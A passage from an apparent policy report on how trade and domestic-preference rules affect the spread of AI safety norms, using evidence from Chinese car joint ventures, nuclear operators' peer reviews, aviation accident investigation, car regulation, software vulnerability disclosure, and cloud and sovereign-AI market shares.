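
Holzinger and colleagues also found that informal contact between governments through institutions made countries more likely to have the same policies, but didn't bring the exact limits those policies set closer together, and may have pushed them slightly apart. Binding rules did bring the limits closer. Something similar could happen with AI safety frameworks. Developers in five countries might all publish one after their staff meet at the same conferences, yet each might set a different threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

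### Know-how from joint ventures in China

In China's car industry, a restrictive rule helped to spread knowledge. Foreign carmakers that wanted to produce and sell cars in China had to form a joint venture with a Chinese company and could own no more than half of it. BMW, for example, built cars with Brilliance, which also made its own cars.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, tested whether Chinese carmakers learned from their foreign joint-venture partners. They checked whether each Chinese company's own cars had the same strengths as its joint venture's cars. For example, if BMW's joint venture made cars with particularly good engines, they looked at whether the cars that Brilliance, its Chinese partner, made on its own had better engines relative to their other features. They used this method because foreign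 carmakers may have chosen the best Chinese companies as partners, which would bias a comparison of companies with and without one. They found this pattern of shared strengths across the industry, and estimate that the joint ventures account for 8.3% of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars from 2001 to 2014.

This is a modest share of a large improvement. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that malfunction rates in Chinese companies' cars fell by more than 75% over the period. Companies without a foreign partner improved too. The estimate compares the joint-venture rule with a policy that lets foreign companies invest freely, not with a closed market, so it shows that forced partnership added something to what foreign companies would have brought anyway. A rule that kept them out would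 presumably have had the opposite effect.

The knowledge moved mainly through workers and suppliers. Workers often left a joint venture for its Chinese partner, and the partner's cars resembled the joint venture's more closely when more of these workers were engineers and designers. Worker moves could explain up to 54% of the knowledge transfer and shared parts suppliers up to 65%, although the two overlap. Formal sales of technology hardly mattered, since only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture.

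China also adopted European emission standards in 2000 while it still limited foreign ownership and required joint ventures to buy at least 40% of their parts locally. Saikawa's interviews in China suggest that companies with the technology to meet the standards lobbied for them, against strong opposition from some domestic firms. A government can evidently import a foreign standard while protecting an industry, particularly when it wants its companies to export.

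The AI rules that most resemble China's would let a foreign developer sell to the government only through a partnership with a local one. If engineers from an American developer and a French partner ran a system together for French ministries, the French engineers would probably learn how the Americans monitor misuse and respond to attacks. The control tests in the American drafts do not encourage such partnerships, because a foreign developer can't pass them by working with an American one.

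### Which AI practices resemble cars

The car results fit the earlier argument that safety work done in training should spread more widely than filters added around a finished model. Ito and colleagues found the largest spillovers for cars built in a single factory, and a model that a developer trains once for all markets is similar.

Developers can vary filters and monitoring by country, much as carmakers build separate versions of a car for Japan and the United States. If a developer runs different filters in different countries because of local law or language, a better filter for one country won't automatically reach the others. As these differences widen, spillovers could shrink before any fall in trade appears in the statistics.

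Safety frameworks, staff training and procedures for approving a release are closer to ISO 14001. A foreign customer can't find them by inspecting the model, so they spread when customers ask for evidence, which may make a developer's practices look better than they are. A framework that a developer writes for itself is weaker evidence than ISO 14001 certification, which comes from an outside body.

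Testing a model before release is a procedure, but it also changes the product if the developer fixes the faults it finds. A Canadian customer benefits when a developer fixes a fault that testers in London found, even if no Canadian developer learns how the testers found it.

The theoretical case that trade spreads standards is also weaker for procedures than for products. Governments can ban imports of a car that fails their emission limits, so exporters must improve it to keep selling there. Governments have less control over how a foreign factory operates. Perkins and Neumayer note that a race to the bottom is more plausible for standards on procedures, because a costly procedure puts a company at a disadvantage without making its product more attractive. A long safety test before an AI release could put a developer at the same disadvantage.

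There is little sign of a race to the bottom in the environmental data. Limits on heavy metals in waste water apply to factories and not to products, so on this theory they should have loosened as trade grew. Holzinger and colleagues found that they became stricter, even though no binding international rule required it. But governments set those limits, and a company deciding whether to run a voluntary test may give in to competition more readily.

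Incident reports don't fit either group. An American who bought an improved Toyota got a more efficient engine, but not Toyota's records of failed designs. None of these studies measured whether trade made companies more willing to share that kind of information with each other.

### Trade between countries of similar strictness

Vogel's mechanism works only when one market is stricter than the other. Most of the evidence on laws comes from developing countries that export to richer ones, and allied countries with advanced AI developers are more alike than those trading partners. If Britain and Canada required the same tests, sales between them would give neither government a reason to raise its standard.

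Practices could still spread between them, because buyers and governments can reward something that no law requires. The US already had fuel-economy rules when Japan introduced its subsidy, and the subsidy improved Japanese cars that were well above the US minimum. In 2009, the passenger cars that Toyota imported into the US averaged 39.4 miles per gallon, against a required 27.5. Similarly, a British bank that paid for better protection against malicious instructions could improve an AI model for Canadian users, even if the two countries had identical laws.

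Similar rules across countries may even help technology spread. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, studied patents on technology that reduces car exhaust emissions. They found that the flow of patents into a country depended on the gap between its standards and those of other countries, rather than on their absolute strictness. Tightening a country's limits by one step on the European scale increased the inflow by about 14%. A company has little reason to patent an advanced exhaust filter in a country where nobody needs one, and it should have equally little reason to patent a method of testing AI models outside the one country whose regulator accepts it.

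Trade between similar countries can also spread weaker practices, and it might have spread the ban on refusals in GSA's March draft. The environmental studies mostly found that standards rose, but they covered a period when voters in rich countries wanted cleaner air and their governments were tightening the rules.

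## How aviation, nuclear power, cars and software share safety information

A manufacturer can sell a cleaner engine abroad without telling anyone there how its earlier designs failed. Aviation, nuclear power, cars and software have each had to set up separate ways to share that information. These industries also differ in how national their suppliers and rules are. If information about failures crosses borders even where countries buy from their own companies, a domestic-preference rule for AI need not stop similar information about AI from doing so.

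### Nuclear power

The Soviet Union, Canada and Britain each developed their own types of reactor, and most operators were utilities serving a single country or region. Information about faults spread poorly. A 1975 accident near Leningrad exposed weaknesses in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but Soviet authorities did not give Chernobyl's operators the details.

American utilities, which bought from competing private suppliers, had a similar problem. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, didn't clearly warn its other customers. Two years later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor from the same company.

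After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989. According to WANO's *Our history*, the accident ended any illusion that operators could work only within their own companies or countries. They had a commercial as well as a moral reason to cooperate. Italy, for example, closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, although none of them had had a comparable accident.

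WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of experts from other operators visits a plant at its request, watches the staff at work and reports strengths and areas for improvement. The first review took place at Hungary's Paks plant in 1992. By 2003 WANO had carried out its 200th, at the South Ukraine plant (WANO 2003). WANO's *Peer review* says that since the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO has moved towards a review every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews company headquarters, where managers decide how much to spend on maintenance.

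Members also report events at their plants to WANO, which screens the reports for lessons that apply elsewhere. If a pump fails in Japan because of a maintenance error, a Canadian operator can check its own procedures even if it uses a different type of reactor. Many problems at nuclear plants involve staff and procedures, so operators can learn from each other without buying the same equipment.

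WANO keeps its reviews strictly confidential, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. A plant manager can therefore admit a weakness without giving evidence to a regulator or an anti-nuclear campaign. But people living near the plant can't find out whether the operator fixed the problem.

Confidentiality also makes the effect of the reviews hard to measure. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, the association's chief executive said that performance indicators had improved steadily since its founding and that members were reporting more events. But regulators tightened their rules and operators replaced old equipment over the same period. There is also no obvious comparison group. A later chief executive said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that all commercial operators are members, with about 430 reactors between them.

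Governments also review one another's national reports on nuclear safety. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, ran a survey about this process, 30 of 32 respondents considered it effective at getting countries to describe and acknowledge problems, though only 13 considered it very effective. These are opinions about written reports, so they don't show that reactors became safer.

Fukushima is evidence that sharing information isn't enough. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some safety equipment. French operators strengthened their flood defences, and the event was known abroad. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi, a WANO member, still had emergency generators in basements when the tsunami struck in 2011.

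### Aviation

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, so most countries' airlines have to buy them from abroad. A crash can therefore involve an American aircraft flown by an Indonesian airline in another country's airspace. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out who may investigate such a crash.

Under the annex, the country where the crash happens normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the country where its operator is based. Each can appoint an accredited representative with the right to visit the scene and examine the wreckage, according to AAIB, Britain's accident investigation agency. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says the lead country can delegate some or all of the work.

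The stated purpose of an investigation under ICAO's *Annex 13* is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country leading the investigation sends a draft report to the other participating countries, considers their comments and normally publishes the final version. An older text of the annex records resolutions from before 1965 that asked countries to promptly tell the country of manufacture about any finding that might affect an aircraft's airworthiness. A defect found in one country could then lead to repairs everywhere.

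Annex 13 deals with accidents after they happen. Regulators also try to prevent accidents by certifying new designs, and the EU and the US rely on each other's certifications. Under their aviation safety agreement, each side can accept the other's approvals with a limited review of its own. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says it drew up a roadmap with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the goal of accepting some approvals "without any further technical review".

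The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the risk in this arrangement. Its software could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and European officials relied on the FAA. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators identified the software's role soon after the first crash, and the FAA warned airlines within ten days. The second crash still happened four months later. Information about the accident had crossed borders quickly, but Boeing had told regulators and pilots too little about the software beforehand, and the interim warning to pilots was not enough.

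Europe responded by checking American designs more closely. Patrick Ky, then EASA's head, told the European Parliament that the agency had stopped reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects, according to the Air Freight News article *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*. He said the change would cover Canadian and Brazilian aircraft too. EASA ran its own flight and simulator tests before it let the MAX fly again. It also made foreign airlines meet equivalent requirements before flying the MAX in its territory, according to O'Connor, in *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*. Airlines had a strong reason to comply because they wanted to keep their European routes.

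Relations took years to recover. In March 2026, Hepher and Plucinska reported for Reuters that EASA's current head, Florian Guillermet, called the two agencies "trustful partners". The agencies have also pledged to strengthen their exchange of safety oversight information, according to the FAA.

Transatlantic trade in aircraft continued throughout this dispute, which shows that regulators can lose trust in each other without dividing the market. The loss of trust also did not reduce the flow of safety information. EASA asked Boeing for more information because it no longer accepted the FAA's conclusions without seeing the evidence. This meant duplicating work, some of which probably made the aircraft safer.

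### Cars

Car companies sell worldwide but face two main sets of safety rules. Most large markets outside North America use regulations written under a 1958 United Nations agreement. A country that applies one of these regulations accepts approvals from other countries that apply it, so a German approval for a headlamp can be valid in Japan. The agreement has 63 member countries and 157 technical regulations, though not every member applies every regulation, according to *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, a page from the German car industry association VDA.

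The US never joined. It has its own standards and lets manufacturers certify that their cars comply, whereas EU authorities must approve a model before it goes on sale, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. The agreement recognises self-certification as an alternative to approval, according to *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015) by OICA, the international association of carmakers, so the practice doesn't itself bar the US from membership. The greater obstacle is that the two sets of standards require different crash tests, lights and other equipment.

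The Center for Automotive Research's *Potential Cost Savings and Additional Benefits of Convergence of Safety Regulations* estimates that differences between EU and US rules cost the car industry $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion a year, more than it pays in tariffs. That is $110 to $140 for each of the roughly 30 million new cars and light trucks sold in the two markets each year. The estimate may be high because it comes from a research group close to an industry that wanted the rules to converge. It covers the cost of compliance, but not any injuries that resulted from slower adoption of safety features.

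Many car safety features have spread despite differences between US and EU rules. Mercedes-Benz and the German supplier Bosch introduced electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, in 1995, and both the US and the EU later made it compulsory. The US requires front airbags in new cars. EU law sets limits on crash injuries without requiring airbags by name, but carmakers install them in almost every new European car too.

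Consumer crash-test ratings also spread across borders. The US government began publishing them in the late 1970s, and organisations in Australia, Japan and Europe set up similar programmes in the 1990s. They could copy the idea without recognising each other's approvals. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby group for US carmakers, notes that Australia had also based its first national car safety standards on the American ones.

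Some car safety features spread slowly because rules prohibited them or didn't require them. The US didn't allow headlights that dim only the part of the beam facing other cars until 2022, about a decade after European drivers could use them. Since 2005, the EU has required car fronts that are less dangerous to pedestrians, but the US only proposed a comparable rule in 2024. Carmakers can leave out pedestrian protection in the US without losing many customers, because it protects people other than the buyer.

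The car industry is better evidence about the effects of different national rules than about the effects of divided markets. Toyota and Volkswagen sell on both sides of the Atlantic, and suppliers such as Bosch sell to competing carmakers. An engineer who develops a better braking system for Europe can still offer it to American customers. If each country had bought only from its own carmakers and suppliers, the same difference in rules might have slowed the spread of safety features much more, as the studies of emission standards suggest.

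Trade also affects what regulators learn about defects. In 1999, Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on vehicles in Saudi Arabia after a series of failures, but it didn't have to inform American regulators. The American recall came in August 2000. Congress then passed the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the US regulator about foreign safety recalls within five working days. The duty applies only if the company sells the same or a substantially similar vehicle in the US, so a company that built entirely separate cars for each market would have no foreign recalls to report.

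### Software flaws

A security flaw in widely used software affects users in many countries at once, and the person who finds it often works for neither the software's maker nor its customers. The finder usually reports it privately to the maker, allows time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publishes it. The flaw receives a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that companies around the world know they are discussing the same problem. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue with US government funding.

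Many companies, including Microsoft and China's Huawei, can issue these numbers for their own products. Independent organisations can issue them too, so a researcher can publish a flaw even if the maker refuses to cooperate. Researchers earn public credit and sometimes a payment from the company. Most reporting is voluntary.

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, or share them with overseas organisations other than the product's maker. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national cyber emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. An intelligence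 agency could therefore learn of a flaw while foreign users had no protection against it.

The government soon showed that it expected prompt reports. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that companies use worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it. A month later, the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months. It's unclear whether officials relied on the new regulation or on the partnership's contract. Either way, other Chinese companies had reason to be more cautious.

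Researchers outside China expected reports of software flaws from the country to largely stop. In *Dragon tails*, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) counted the Chinese organisations that software companies credited with finding flaws. They checked for changes when the rule first appeared in draft, when China published it and when it took effect. They found no significant change in the records of Apple, VMware or Red Hat, which distributes open-source software.

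Credits to Chinese organisations in Microsoft's records did fall sharply, from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. Scott and colleagues used earlier trends and credits to other countries to predict how many credits Chinese organisations would have received without an intervention. They predicted about 27 a month after June 2020. The actual average was about 11, or 61% lower than predicted (95% interval 37% to 86%).

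China's rule probably wasn't the main cause of the drop in Chinese credits. One company, Qihoo 360, earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. The US had added Qihoo to its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies, on 5 June 2020. Scott and colleagues consider this a better explanation than the draft Chinese regulation, which appeared in early July. If they're right, the trade restriction caused more of the measured drop in disclosure than the regulation did.

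That damage may be smaller than it looks, because credits to individuals and to organisations of unknown nationality rose by a similar amount as Chinese credits fell. Microsoft may have kept receiving some of the same reports, or worked through a backlog, without naming the source. Scott and colleagues also describe their model as a proof of concept, and it predicts from only one other data series.

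More recent figures also suggest that China remains connected to the shared catalogue. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted 2,099 flaws in Chinese companies' products published between October 2025 and September 2026. About 94% had a CVE number, and the other 122 appeared only in a Chinese database. An independent organisation, VulDB, issued 44% of the CVE numbers on behalf of researchers, so a large part of this openness did not depend on the Chinese companies. But nobody outside the Chinese government can count the flaws that companies reported to the ministry and never published.

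Mosk mainly studies a case where companies restricted a tool but shared the results. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's terms barred companies controlled from China or Russia. Relative to Chinese companies, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published. Chinese users of American software could still install the fixes, but Huawei could not use the model to search its own code.

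China's rule eventually changed what foreign companies were willing to share. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws so they can prepare protections for their customers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft restricted access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, after investigating whether a leak from the programme had led to a series of hacks. Those companies no longer receive sample attack code and now get a general description when Microsoft releases the fix, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

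US export controls require companies to check whether a recipient is affiliated with a government before sharing some information on flaws, according to the law firm Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*. China's rule can require the recipient to give that information to the Chinese government, so a company that wants to warn a Chinese partner may find it safest to wait.

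### Strains on the shared catalogue

The CVE catalogue is used worldwide but depends on US government funding. In April 2025, MITRE's $57.8 million contract came within a day of expiring before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended it by 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that MITRE and CISA have since renegotiated the contract and that the programme now appears to have a protected place in CISA's budget. Members of Congress have also considered writing CISA's role into law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, reports that CISA officials support giving the programme a more stable basis but have warned against rules that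 would make it hard to adapt.

The scare prompted others to build alternatives. A member of the programme's board announced a non-profit foundation to take over the work, and Luxembourg's cyber response centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The EU has had its own public vulnerability database since May 2025. These would be useful backups if the American funding failed. But if they assigned separate numbers to the same flaw without linking them, a hospital in Belgium could fail to recognise an American warning about software it uses.

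AI has meanwhile made flaws much easier to find. The catalogue added more than 67,000 entries between January and mid-September 2026 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). The US standards institute used to add severity scores and other details to entries, but now does so for only a minority of them. Users in every country benefit from the catalogue, so its overload affects them all.

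Europe has also introduced compulsory reporting, though with a narrower scope than China's. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explains that the EU law requires companies to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents. Reports of exploited flaws are less dangerous to share because at least some attackers already know about them. If a company reports a flaw that attackers haven't found, a government could use it in an attack of its own.

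### Fear, trust and trade

| Industry | Suppliers and rules | Who must report | Who sees the reports | What helped or hindered sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Often national reactor designs and national regulators | Operators, as members of WANO | Other operators | Fear that one accident would harm all; outsiders can't check the results |
| Aviation | A few makers selling worldwide; treaty rules | The country where an accident happens | Countries linked to the aircraft, then usually the public | Clear rights to take part; too much reliance on one regulator before the MAX |
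| Cars | Makers selling worldwide; two main sets of rules | Makers, to national regulators | Regulators and, for recalls, the public | Shared products and suppliers; rules that prohibited some features |
| Software flaws | The same code in many countries | Mostly nobody; in China, makers within two days | The maker, then the public; in China, state bodies first | Credit and payment for finders; fear that governments will exploit reports |

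A common fear of accidents and a body everyone trusts may matter more than trade in getting companies to share safety information. The best support for this is nuclear power, whose operators built a worldwide exchange although many of them used national designs and sold electricity only at home. Companies can therefore share without an open market, though there is little independent evidence that the sharing made nuclear plants much safer.

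In aviation and cars, though, the right to information depends on trade. Annex 13 gives a country a full role in an investigation if it has a link to the aircraft, such as having designed or registered it. If every country flew only domestic aircraft on domestic routes, few foreign investigators would have that role. The American duty to report foreign recalls would no longer apply if companies sold different cars in each country. A divided market could end much of this exchange even if no government changed its rules on safety information. WANO's exchange would continue, because any company that runs a reactor qualifies, no matter where it bought the reactor.

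Sharing safety information requires trust, even where trade continues. Europe kept buying Boeing aircraft while it stopped relying on the FAA's judgment, and Chinese companies kept using Microsoft software after they lost early warnings about its flaws. In Microsoft's case, the deciding factor was who else would see the report. A domestic-preference rule doesn't have to change who sees such reports, but if it comes with a duty to send sensitive ones to one government, foreign developers may hesitate to share information with the companies it covers.

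One objection to using these cases as models for AI is that the industries cooperated only after disasters, which is true of WANO and the American duty to report foreign recalls but less true of the others. Governments adopted Annex 13 in 1951 as part of building an international aviation system, and the CVE catalogue began in 1999 because security companies were using different names for the same flaws. Routine crashes and hacks gave people plenty of reasons to want both, but neither needed a single catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. A bigger problem is that all four cases come from industries where some form of sharing took hold, so they can't show how often similar attempts fail.

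The objection that the participants weren't direct rivals has more force for nuclear power than for aviation or software. A Japanese utility loses no customers when it helps a French one. Boeing and Airbus do compete, but under Annex 13 governments investigate accidents and usually publish what they find, so the companies don't have to volunteer information to each other. Google's researchers look for flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products, and those companies know that Google will normally publish a flaw after a deadline, whether or not they have fixed it.

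AI developers resemble aircraft makers and software companies more than nuclear utilities, because they compete for the same customers and engineers. A confidential association modeled on the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) would require them to show their weaknesses to their closest competitors. Outside investigators, or researchers free to publish, would need less goodwill from the developers but more access to their models.

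## How far AI markets have divided along national lines

Domestic-preference rules can close the trade channels through which safety norms spread only if buyers switch to national suppliers, and as of late 2026 few have. American companies still provide most of the cloud computing that allied countries buy, and many products sold as "sovereign AI" run on American chips, cloud software or models.

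### Who supplies the cloud

The best market figures are for cloud computing, the rented computing power that customers use to run much of their AI. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70% of the European market, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

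The European companies' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Their share therefore fell from 29%, worth roughly €3 billion, to 15%, worth about €9 billion.

Synergy counts what customers pay for infrastructure, developer platforms and hosted private clouds. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026), which Amazon's cloud business commissioned, points out that Synergy doesn't disclose its data or method and appears to leave out finished software that customers use online. It cites a wider estimate of €147 billion for the European market in 2024, more than twice Synergy's figure. Germany's SAP and Microsoft both sell a lot of online software, so it's unclear whether a wider count would raise the European share.

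Copenhagen Economics takes the stable 15% as a sign that European providers are keeping pace with the market. But among the five larger providers whose growth it could measure, only SAP grew faster than the market, at 29% a year from 2022 to 2025 compared with about 25% for the market. The French company OVHcloud grew 11% a year. These are worldwide revenues, so they're only a rough guide to sales in Europe.

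Public bodies buy from the same American companies. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined 1,588 cloud services used by the Dutch central government and found that more than half came from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The auditors counted services rather than spending, so the three companies' share of Dutch government spending could be higher or lower.

Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. For other allies, the available rankings cover whole regions, so they could hide a country where a local company does much better. In mid-2024, three American companies had the largest cloud revenues in the Asia-Pacific region outside China, which includes Japan, South Korea and India, followed by Japan's NTT. In the group of countries that includes Canada, the six largest providers were all American.

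The three companies' worldwide share was 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. That is lower than their share in Europe, partly because Chinese providers dominate China.

Market shares for AI models are less reliable because many people use models for free, and companies can run open ones on their own computers without paying the developer.

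### Sovereign products with American parts

Governments worried about this dependence have created a market for AI that they can control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reviews what five large American companies and a selection of smaller firms sell as sovereign AI. It concludes that the American offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them.

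Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, sells complete data centres that it calls AI factories. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries as of June 2026, often run by the national telephone company. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. The buyer controls the building and the data but would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another company's chips.

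OpenAI had 18 national partnerships in the same month. It adapts its models to a country's language and public services, and about half of the partnerships include data centres. Partner countries can't inspect or modify the underlying model. They also depend on OpenAI's plans, which can change. The company shelved its data-centre project in Britain, for example.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell three kinds of sovereign cloud. In the first, the American company runs the service but adds controls, such as letting customers keep their own encryption keys. In the second, a local company runs it with American technology. S3NS, for example, belongs mostly to the French group Thales and uses Google's cloud software. The third, mainly for defence and intelligence agencies, is disconnected from the American company's worldwide network and sometimes from the internet.

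All three would normally count as foreign technology, but they affect safety norms differently. Staff at a French company that runs Google's software may learn how Google protects a system, much as Chinese engineers learned from foreign carmakers in joint ventures. An AI developer can't quickly install a fix in a disconnected cloud, and it relies on local staff to monitor for misuse.

Many of the smaller companies have government support. India's IT ministry chose Sarvam to build a national model, and South Korea selected five teams to build theirs with public money and computing power. Japan is backing Rapidus, which aims to make advanced chips at home. But all the smaller sovereign suppliers that Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed depended significantly on foreign resources, such as Nvidia's chip designs, Taiwanese factories or models built abroad. Developers still usually make a national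 model by adapting an American open-weight one.

Some sovereignty projects connect allied countries. The Canadian developer Cohere agreed to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha to offer governments and businesses an alternative to the large American companies. A safety practice developed in Toronto could reach German ministries through Cohere even if both governments stopped buying American AI.

The Stanford study is better evidence of what companies offer than of what customers buy. It relies on public information, covers only products explicitly marketed as sovereign, and doesn't estimate their share of any national market. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author consults for Google. The authors say they worked independently. Their advice to accept some dependence suits the funders, although their warning that complete packages can lock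 customers in does not.

### How much the European proposal could shift

The European Commission wants European providers to have 30% of the cloud and AI computing market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the proposed law is more likely to preserve the status quo.

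Warso and Irion object mainly to the four assurance levels. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, which large American companies can generally meet. Level 2 would still allow sovereign clouds that involve those companies. They also worry that the levels could become a ceiling, because a public body couldn't demand a higher one for an activity that doesn't help preserve public order. They want the law to favour open-source software and multiple suppliers by default.

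But even level 1 might exclude Chinese companies. According to Inside Global Tech, another blog from the law firm Covington, a foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign authority. China imposes such a duty on companies for flaws in their own products.

Level 3 generally requires European ownership, but the Commission could make an exception for countries that meet conditions on data protection, security of supply and market access. The EU has already formally recognised the data protection of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, at least for some transfers, so their companies may have a better chance of qualifying than American ones. Level 4 allows no such exception.

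The Commission expects 20% of public-sector uses to need level 2, 9% to need level 3 and 1% to need level 4. It assumes the public sector makes up about 14% of demand for public cloud services, so levels 3 and 4 would reserve 10% of that 14%, or 1.4% of the market, for European-controlled companies. If foreign companies now supply 85% of that business, the European share would rise from 15% to about 16.2%. Excluding foreign companies from level 2 as well would raise it to about 18.6%.

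These estimates are rough. The split between levels is based on discussions with only three public authorities and counts uses rather than money. Sensitive systems could cost more than ordinary ones, which would make the reserved share of spending larger. *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, an opinion from the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board, was still negative on the second attempt.

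Agence Europe contrasts the 30% target with what it calls an optimistic Commission scenario, in which European providers reach only 17%. In the central scenario, they stay at 15%. Both may be forecasts of what would happen without the law, in which case they don't show that the Commission expects the law to fail.

The law may well shift more demand than these sums imply. About 70% of public-sector systems in the EU still run on the public bodies' own computers, and the Commission thinks nearly half of those could move to the cloud. European providers could win that business without persuading anyone to leave Amazon. Reliable public contracts could also help them grow. Amazon won one in 2013, a $600 million cloud contract from the CIA.

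The rules could spread to private buyers too. Inside Global Tech notes that the Commission could later require essential companies in some sectors, possibly including energy, health care and transport, to assess their cloud suppliers in a similar way. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* reports that the Commission hopes level 1 will become the standard in the private market. That would keep more data in Europe but wouldn't exclude American companies. In public tenders, the preference for EU value could be worth up to 15 of 120 points, enough to decide a close contest.

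But to reach 30%, European providers would need almost 14 percentage points beyond what levels 3 and 4 could give them, mostly from private customers. Those customers would have to choose European providers over competitors that invest far more. Copenhagen Economics counts more than €45 billion in planned European investment over five years. Synergy says American cloud providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, so they spend that much in little more than a year.

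The transition might look like the Commission's own sovereign cloud contract, for which it chose four suppliers in April 2026. The contract is worth up to €180 million over six years. Three of the suppliers were European companies or groups of them, and the fourth was a partnership that included Mistral and S3NS, which uses Google technology. European suppliers can evidently win such contracts, but this one is worth at most €30 million a year on average, about 0.05% of the European cloud market.

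Warso and Irion are probably right about the market as a whole for the next few years, though the law could make a real difference to the most sensitive government systems. They see continued dependence as a failure, but it would at least keep open the trade channels through which safety norms can spread.

### Models that cross borders without a sale

A ministry in Ottawa can download an open-weight model from China or the US and run it on Canadian computers. The developer may earn nothing, so its foreign sales don't include this use. Sales figures therefore make national markets look more separate than they are, particularly where a local company sells its own version of a foreign model.

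Downloaded model weights keep the effects of safety work done in training, although users can retrain a copy to remove refusals. The download doesn't include the filters and monitoring that the developer runs on its own computers. If the developer discovers a fault, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is a capable model with weak safeguards. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, it got an average of 17 steps into a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. The leading American models averaged 28.5, with their surrounding safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

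Moonshot warned users that the model might make unexpected decisions when instructions were unclear, and advised them to set explicit limits. Anyone who downloads the model can read that advice but is free to ignore it. Open weights are better at spreading knowledge about safety than at getting users to act on it, since researchers anywhere can examine the model and publish what they find.

If a purchasing rule leads buyers to replace an American company's hosted model with an open one, they may lose some protection even though they still use foreign technology. Whether they do depends on who runs the new model. A careful national provider could add its own filters and monitoring, which might work better than those of a foreign developer that doesn't know the local language.

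### The American export programme

The US government is trying to keep allied markets open to its own companies. A July 2025 executive order set up federal support for exporting complete packages of American AI. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) says these packages would combine chips, data storage, cloud services and networking, all sold only by American providers. The order also lists AI models, security measures and applications.

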